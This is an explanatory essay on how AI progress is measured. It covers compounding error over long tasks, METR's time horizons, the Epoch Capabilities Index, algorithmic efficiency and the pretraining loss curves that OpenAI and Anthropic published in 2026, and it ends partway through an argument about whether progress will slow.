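The formula for a 20-token answer applies equally to a task of n steps. If every step is equally hard, mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

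n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps, while the much smaller rise from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than 6,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) concludes that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. For the task length it completes half the time to double at regular intervals, starting from one step, its accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains in accuracy keep shrinking while the task length grows exponentially. The same formula can also support pessimism, because for any fixed p below one,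 p^n eventually falls to almost nothing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same assumptions in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

When p is close to one, n is about 0.69/(1 − p), or 0.69 times the number of steps per mistake, which is essentially the spam filter's cases per error. The compounding argument is therefore a change of scale. There is a good practical reason to prefer the new scale, but it doesn't by itself make returns to compute increase. If mistakes per step fell as slowly as Chinchilla's reducible loss, doubling the task length would require 91 times the compute, or a little over three years of growth at fourfold a year. The task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have doubled every few months. Compounding can't explain that pace unless mistakes per step have fallen much faster than the loss, presumably because of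 better training methods and longer reasoning as well as more compute.

### An experiment with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so simple that a model could fail only by making mistakes in execution. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

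All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of at most 95.5% per step, clearly lower than its accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to be shrinking, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

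Accuracy fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories affected them no less.

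Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their context also excludes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may help, since deleting the history improved models that didn't reason. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

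The researchers then measured the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, 120 steps correspond to an accuracy of 99.81% per step and 2,176 to 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step therefore corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length.

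This is good evidence that a short test can miss large differences, but weak evidence about how long a job these models could do. An agent with access to a computer would write a few lines of code to add the numbers perfectly. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

Self-conditioning makes mistakes depend on earlier mistakes, and it makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Dependence can also make them easier than predicted. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on the familiar half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 25% of 138-step tasks. It would actually complete 53%, because it always finishes the familiar ones.

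Steps aren't equally hard either. Consider a task with 100 routine steps, each of which a model gets right 99.9% of the time, and one difficult decision, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its chance of success is 54%. Halving its mistakes on the routine steps raises this to 57%, and eliminating them raises it only to 60%, so returns to better execution diminish quickly on a task like this.

The assumption that mistakes are final is probably least realistic for software, where an agent can run tests and read error messages. If a model gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good. The task length it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as from making a tenth as many mistakes. But an agent that misunderstands what a client wants may not find out until it has delivered the work.

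### Ord's half-life

In 2025 Ord proposed a similar model for real agents, with time in place of steps. The time is how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, a *constant hazard*, then it completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T)

where λ is the failure rate and T is the length it completes half the time. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, since each further T of length halves the chance of success. It also determines the length an agent can manage at any other level of reliability:

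| Required success rate | Share of the half-life | With a half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 1.4% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 1 minute |

An employer who needs 99% reliability can therefore delegate only very short tasks, even to an agent with a long half-life. But on this model the ratio between the task length at 99% reliability and the half-life is constant, so when the half-life doubles, that task length doubles too.

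Ord found that a constant hazard fitted METR's early results reasonably well. People's success on the same tasks fell more slowly with length, which Ord thought might reflect a better ability to correct earlier mistakes. But the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks described above would produce the same pattern, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify the cause.

### How METR measures the time horizon

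METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources of tasks. SWAA contains short software tasks, HCAST contains longer and harder ones, and RE-Bench contains research engineering problems in machine learning.

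People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length, t. Each model makes around eight attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ( α(log h − log t) )

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for hinted tests, α sets how steeply the chance of success falls with task length t, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a 12-hour horizon then completes 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, the figures would be 84% and 6%, so the two curves differ mainly on tasks well beyond the horizon.

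METR originally estimated that the task-length horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.3-fold and 7-fold a year.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task suite "nearly saturated". Metavert notes that, as of October 2026, METR had published no horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

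METR released a new version in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding.

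### How far to trust the horizon

The human times are a weak point, especially for long tasks. In the version before November's, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The successes are also uncertain, since a METR review cited by Metavert judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate.

These problems affect the horizon itself more than its growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference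 between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical person, and the true growth would be faster than measured. METR has not released the data needed to test this.

Some doublings can also be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of that time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,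 although both are tenfold increases.

The largest doubts concern ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. These imply horizons, at 80% success, of roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also inferred horizons for the same models from their general benchmark scores, and these were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap may come from this indirect method, and some from differences in how the companies and METR choose tasks and judge success.

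METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies to well-specified tasks with checkable results, and it doesn't mean that a model can take over a day and a half of someone's job.

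### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons require expensive human trials. Epoch AI instead combines scores from existing benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied to around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The aim is to get past the floor and ceiling of any single benchmark. The method assumes that each model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

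score = σ( α(C − D) )

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 4, and both have a slope of 1.

| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Progress seems to stall after the second model on the easy benchmark and to speed up on the hard one, but both steps are two units on the index. The index is calculated by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit a large table of scores, which puts models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

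Epoch AI used the index to look for a change in the pace of progress among 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

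The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, since two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the random resamples, depending on the criterion. Its size and date are much less certain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth curve would fit better than a sudden break.

A few models can change such estimates greatly. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that progress had sped up 1.86 times if the break in the trend came at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it came at Opus 4.6. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

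### One picture on different axes

The index rises almost in a straight line, while the time horizon rises increasingly steeply. Epoch AI publishes figures that allow the two to be compared directly, though it and METR sometimes tested the same model at different reasoning settings.

| Model | Average score on METR's tasks | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 5 minutes | 126 |
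| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 41% | 9 minutes | 130 |
| o1 | 56% | 39 minutes | 142 |
| o3 | 65% | 91 minutes | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 137 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes | 150 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the average score about doubled, the index rose by 24 points, and the horizon grew 54-fold.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither chart shows the true shape of progress, because nobody has an *interval scale* for AI capability. On an interval scale, one more unit always means the same amount of whatever the scale measures. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale for temperature, but exam marks don't form one for mathematical ability, since marks of 60% and 40% show which student did better but not how much better they are at mathematics. Without an interval scale, any transformation of the scores that keeps the models in order is equally legitimate,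 and some of these can turn a straight line into an exponential curve or a plateau.

METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Models generally attempt the whole METR suite, so a model's fitted ability depends almost entirely on how many tasks it completes. The logarithm of the horizon therefore rises almost linearly with the average score, and the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points, according to Lewis. A chart of the horizon on a logarithmic axis looks much like a chart of raw scores or of Epoch's index.

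METR measured the human times, so the exponential relationship between score and horizon is an empirical finding. Lewis suggests that it reflects a fact about people, who need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. Studies of human response times support this, since the times typically follow a lognormal distribution and a given difference in ability multiplies them by a constant factor. If difficulty is the natural scale, steady gains in an AI system's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon.

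Using the time horizon itself as the scale of capability has odd consequences. METR estimates horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On this scale, the 426-minute gain between the two versions is larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

The distances between models on the index come from its assumed S-curve. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits Epoch's data just as well as a logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), but implies different distances. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the models' order.

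Lewis also suspects that the 2024 acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. They separate similar models more sharply than older benchmarks do, with average slopes about 1.5 times as steep. METR's suite has a similar transition, from the short SWAA tasks to HCAST. Changes in the tests might therefore have contributed to both accelerations, in which case neither would be independent confirmation of the other. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since Epoch's model is designed to allow for differences in slope and may have done so correctly.

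### How much of the argument to accept

A sudden change in the rate of progress depends less on the choice of scale than a curve's overall shape does. Suppose true capability is some smooth function f of the index x. Its growth rate is then f′(x) × dx/dt. At a sudden break, f′(x) is the same immediately before and after, so it cancels when one rate is divided by the other. If progress on the index did suddenly speed up by a factor of 1.85, it would show the same speedup at that moment on every smooth rescaling of the index.

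This reply protects Epoch's result only if the break was sudden, which 17 points can't establish. A gradual acceleration can disappear when the axis changes, just as an exponential curve becomes straight on a logarithmic axis. The reply also fails if the scale itself has a kink where new benchmarks take over. Whether the 2024 acceleration is real therefore depends more on this suspected artefact than on the general lack of an interval scale.

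Someone could also defend the horizon without claiming that it measures capability. Hours of human work are a scale with a true zero, and employers pay by the hour, so an agent that could reliably do jobs twice as long might well be worth twice as much. Lewis finds this reasonable but thinks horizons are only loosely linked to usefulness. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a gain of roughly 20%, with many caveats.

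Some intervals are still meaningful without an exact scale. Lewis concedes that people can roughly compare some gaps, and would agree, for instance, that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Physicists once had only thermometers that disagreed with one another, and they arrived at a true temperature scale by improving theory and measurement together. AI researchers may do something similar, but they haven't yet. For now, the claims that AI capability is growing exponentially or that it shows diminishing returns are incomplete without a named measure.

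### Claims that need no capability scale

Rankings stay the same under any change of axis that preserves order. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its results on a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model. Calling the step "substantial" requires an interval scale, but ranking Mythos 5.2 above Fable 5.1 does not. Such a change of axis also doesn't affect claims about how many months one developer takes to match another's model, or how much less compute a new method needs to reach an old score.

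Cost per completed task has a natural unit, dollars. Suppose an attempt costs $5 in computation and $20 of a person's time to check, and the user repeats it until it succeeds. A completed task then costs $50 on average at a success rate of 50%, $31 at 80%, $26 at 95% and $25 at 99%, so the returns to reliability diminish sharply. If each failure instead does $10,000 of damage before anyone notices, raising the success rate from 95% to 99% cuts the expected damage per attempt from $500 to $100, a saving far larger than the $5 spent on computation.

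Researchers can also measure performance on a single task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot covers only one task, and the models differ in much more than scale. Repeating it with models that differ only in training compute would show how many hours of human work a tenfold increase in compute saves.

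## Loss over time with more compute and better algorithms

A tenfold increase in compute lowers pretraining loss only slightly, but developers have taken less than two years on average to achieve each tenfold increase, and they have also learned to use compute better. Pretraining loss is convenient for separating these two trends because researchers know roughly how it depends on compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures showing how the loss had fallen from model to model.

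### Steady gains from growing inputs

If compute grows by a factor g every year, and the reducible loss falls as the power b of compute, then after t years

reducible loss = R₀ · g^(−bt)

where R₀ is the starting value. This is an exponential decline in time, with a halving time of ln 2 / (b · ln g). At Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 and fourfold yearly growth in compute, the reducible loss falls by 19% a year and halves every 3.3 years. Each year's 19% takes four times as much compute as the last, so the returns to compute diminish as steeply as ever.

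The same 19% yearly cut in reducible loss lowers total loss by less each year. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.247, total loss falls by 0.047 in the first year, 0.038 in the second and 0.031 in the third. A chart of total loss by date should therefore flatten even if progress continues at the same rate. If the yearly fall stays constant or grows, something else must have changed.

### Effective compute

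Training recipes change over time. A better architecture, optimiser or selection of text lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new model. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that number.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10^25 FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. Matching the 2026 model would take 10^26 FLOP on the scaling curve of the 2025 recipe. Efficiency has therefore risen 3.3-fold and effective compute tenfold.

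In the table, compute grows fourfold a year and the reducible loss starts at Chinchilla's level.

| | No gain in efficiency | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 4-fold | 12-fold | 24-fold |
| Reducible loss after 1 year | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
| After 2 years | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.093 |
| After 3 years | 0.130 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Halving time | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

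Estimating efficiency this way magnifies small errors. Because loss responds weakly to compute, a 10% difference in reducible loss corresponds to about a doubling of compute. At Chinchilla's level of loss, the variation of about 0.02 between random seeds alone corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in compute. The old recipe's curve usually has to be extrapolated too, because researchers rarely train an outdated model at the newest scale just for comparison.

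### Why estimates range from twofold to tenfold a year

| Estimate | Basis | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy benchmarks, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| An earlier estimate of 22,000-fold in total | Language model loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores of released models | About 6-fold |
| Rumours that Davidson has heard | AI companies' own calculations, Davidson guesses | 10-fold |

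These differences compound quickly. Over six years, the lowest rate multiplies efficiency by about 44 and Ho and colleagues' rate by about 47,000.

The lowest figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare losses because the training text differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives the factor of 44.

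Patel and Han measured only pretraining, while Ho and colleagues based their estimate on the benchmark scores of finished models, which also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run. An estimate that divides capability by training compute leaves out that added cost.

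Scale may be the largest source of disagreement. Patel and Han's largest runs used about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and the value of an improvement probably depends on the size of the run.

### Whether better algorithms only shift the curve

Researchers often find that a better method lowers a learning curve without making it steeper. To see what this implies for efficiency, suppose the reducible loss is a·C^(−b) with the old recipe and a′·C^(−b′) with the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old recipe needs

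(a/a′)^(1/b) · C^(b′/b − 1)

times as much compute. If the exponents are equal, this factor is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the factor grows as a power of compute, and the improvement is *scale-dependent*.

Davidson gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In the example, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain follows a power law between those points, the new exponent is 11% larger than the old one. Starting from Chinchilla's 0.154, it would rise to 0.171, and halving the reducible loss would take 58 times the compute instead of 91. Returns would still diminish steeply despite the fourfold gain in efficiency.

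The best evidence for such effects comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain the 22,000-fold estimate in the table. In tests on small models, well-known innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations assessed only from the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained. Training runs at several scales then showed that transformers had a larger compute exponent than LSTMs. Extrapolated to modern scales, the identified gains came to 6,930-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers.

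Most of the other innovations they tested showed little sign of scale dependence, so the usual claim holds for most improvements but not for the one that seems to have mattered most. Sharma and Kaplan regarded the exponents of transformers and LSTMs as very similar, but they were discussing how loss falls with parameters, so the two findings may not conflict. The figure of 6,930 is an extrapolation, and a small error in either exponent would change it greatly.

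Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between parameters and text is another exception, although people rarely call it an algorithm. Following it lowers the data term of the Chinchilla formula by 28% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 15% under Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice. Developers who switched therefore got a lower loss for the same compute, and their loss also fell faster as compute grew.

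Patel and Han suspect that better data, the largest factor they found, may matter less at large scale. A small model has little capacity and benefits from careful filtering, while a large one can learn from almost any useful text. Strict filtering would also force the large model to repeat the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han expect model research to matter more at large scale, because they think its main contribution was to make large runs possible. Without it, training can become unstable or run out of memory as networks grow. When that happens, the old recipe has no loss curve to compare with at that scale, so the efficiency gain has no definite value.

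Scale dependence matters most when estimating how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing, as in some forecasts of automated AI research. In Davidson's first example, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms but only the 2025 compute of 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, the relevant gain is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, in which case the correction is small, but it grows if they wait longer. If researchers had discovered the mixture of experts at 10^22 FLOP, the power law above would put its gain at 1.8-fold at that scale, while a company that first measured it at 10^25 FLOP would report 4-fold.

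### OpenAI's curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's code, hoping developers would base shared safety standards on the measure. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

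At these losses, the geometric mean probability of the right token is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. An observer who saw only the change from 40% to 47% would have had no reason to expect new mathematics.

Most of the fall came late. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart, and that rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who found the sevenfold acceleration in their analysis for METR, date its start to February 2026 and exclude OpenAI's unreleased model from the fit. METR has since estimated the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

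How soon OpenAI reaches the next major capabilities depends heavily on what caused the break. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, and the unreleased model is at 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 more than two years.

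### What could have caused the break

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

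A rough calculation supports gw. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's code has no floor and falls as the 0.05 power of effective compute, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found. Effective compute then has to grow 1.6-fold a year for the loss to fall by 0.022 a year from 0.90, and 45-fold for it to fall by 0.156 from 0.82. If a loss of 0.45 is irreducible and the rest follows Chinchilla's exponent, the required growth is 1.4-fold and 15-fold. Under either assumption, the implied growth before 2026 was far slower than the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for training compute alone.

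Under the same assumptions, growth averaged only 2.7-fold or 2-fold a year over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.761. The slow years therefore look at least as strange as the fast ones. These estimates depend on exponents that researchers measured on ordinary text with older training recipes, and code may behave differently.

The measurement could also explain part of the pattern. Ord has raised this possibility; Mowshowitz doubts it but says that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens raises the average by 11% for an equally good model. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the new tokenizer could have hidden real progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. It would not explain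 the flat stretch after GPT-4o unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The test set consists of code, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the details developers adjust to improve pretraining. A model trained on more code should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it has not improved at anything else.

The remaining candidate is better algorithms, possibly found with help from AI systems. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need each model's training compute and number of tokens, and the losses of small models trained with each year's recipe. If OpenAI was using a backlog of compute, training compute should jump in 2026. If the algorithms improved unusually fast, the small models' losses at fixed compute should drop sharply. A backlog of research could cause the same drop, and only the dates of the discoveries would distinguish the two. A measurement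 artefact should disappear if OpenAI tests the same models on other text and reports the loss per character. Raschka has asked for the simplest of these checks, the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart), lists the values from both companies along with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

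| Model | Company's own loss measure | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

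Anthropic's curve drops less sharply in 2026 than the Chinese report suggests. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), then at a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, to the unreleased November model (0.225). Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That weakens the case for a sudden industry-wide advance and fits gw's account of a problem specific to OpenAI.

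The losses can't be used to tell which company has the better base model, because the test sets differ. Percentage declines aren't comparable either, because they depend on how much of the loss is irreducible, and neither company has published that figure. Anthropic's loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, but the reducible part fell by 47% if the irreducible loss is 0.15, and by 67% if it is 0.20.

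The curves also don't show the returns to compute. Anthropic has disclosed only that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability, so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. This is credible because Kaplan can see the data, but outsiders can't calculate the share due to algorithms without knowing how much compute each model used. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and much of this doesn't appear in the total for a final run.

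### What loss leaves out

The rows for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 illustrate Kaplan's main objection to using loss alone. The three base models predict text about equally well, but the index rises by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect this gain because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss.

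Capability indices show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models, which appeared about halfway through the period when OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In a note of December 5, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens at some times and mainly in loss at others. Epoch AI's index lets models use as many tokens as they need, so it could rise steadily during both kinds of period.

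The table is consistent with this, but it also shows that we can infer little about capability from a given fall in loss. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on the index. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the index rose by 27 points. At the earlier rate, that fall in loss would have added 50 points even without further progress in reinforcement learning.

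Developers can also change the loss without changing the finished model much. Kaplan's examples include lowering the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining and adding a second training objective. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a company under a binding limit could let it worsen at almost no commercial cost and make up for it with reinforcement learning.

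## What diminishing returns imply for forecasts of capability

Loss curves don't say what the next models will be able to do, or when. The argument that AI progress will slow down needs four premises:

1. Returns to compute are sublinear.
2. Spending, chips and electricity cannot keep multiplying.
3. Better algorithms will not make up the difference.
4. The capabilities that matter track the measures that are slowing.

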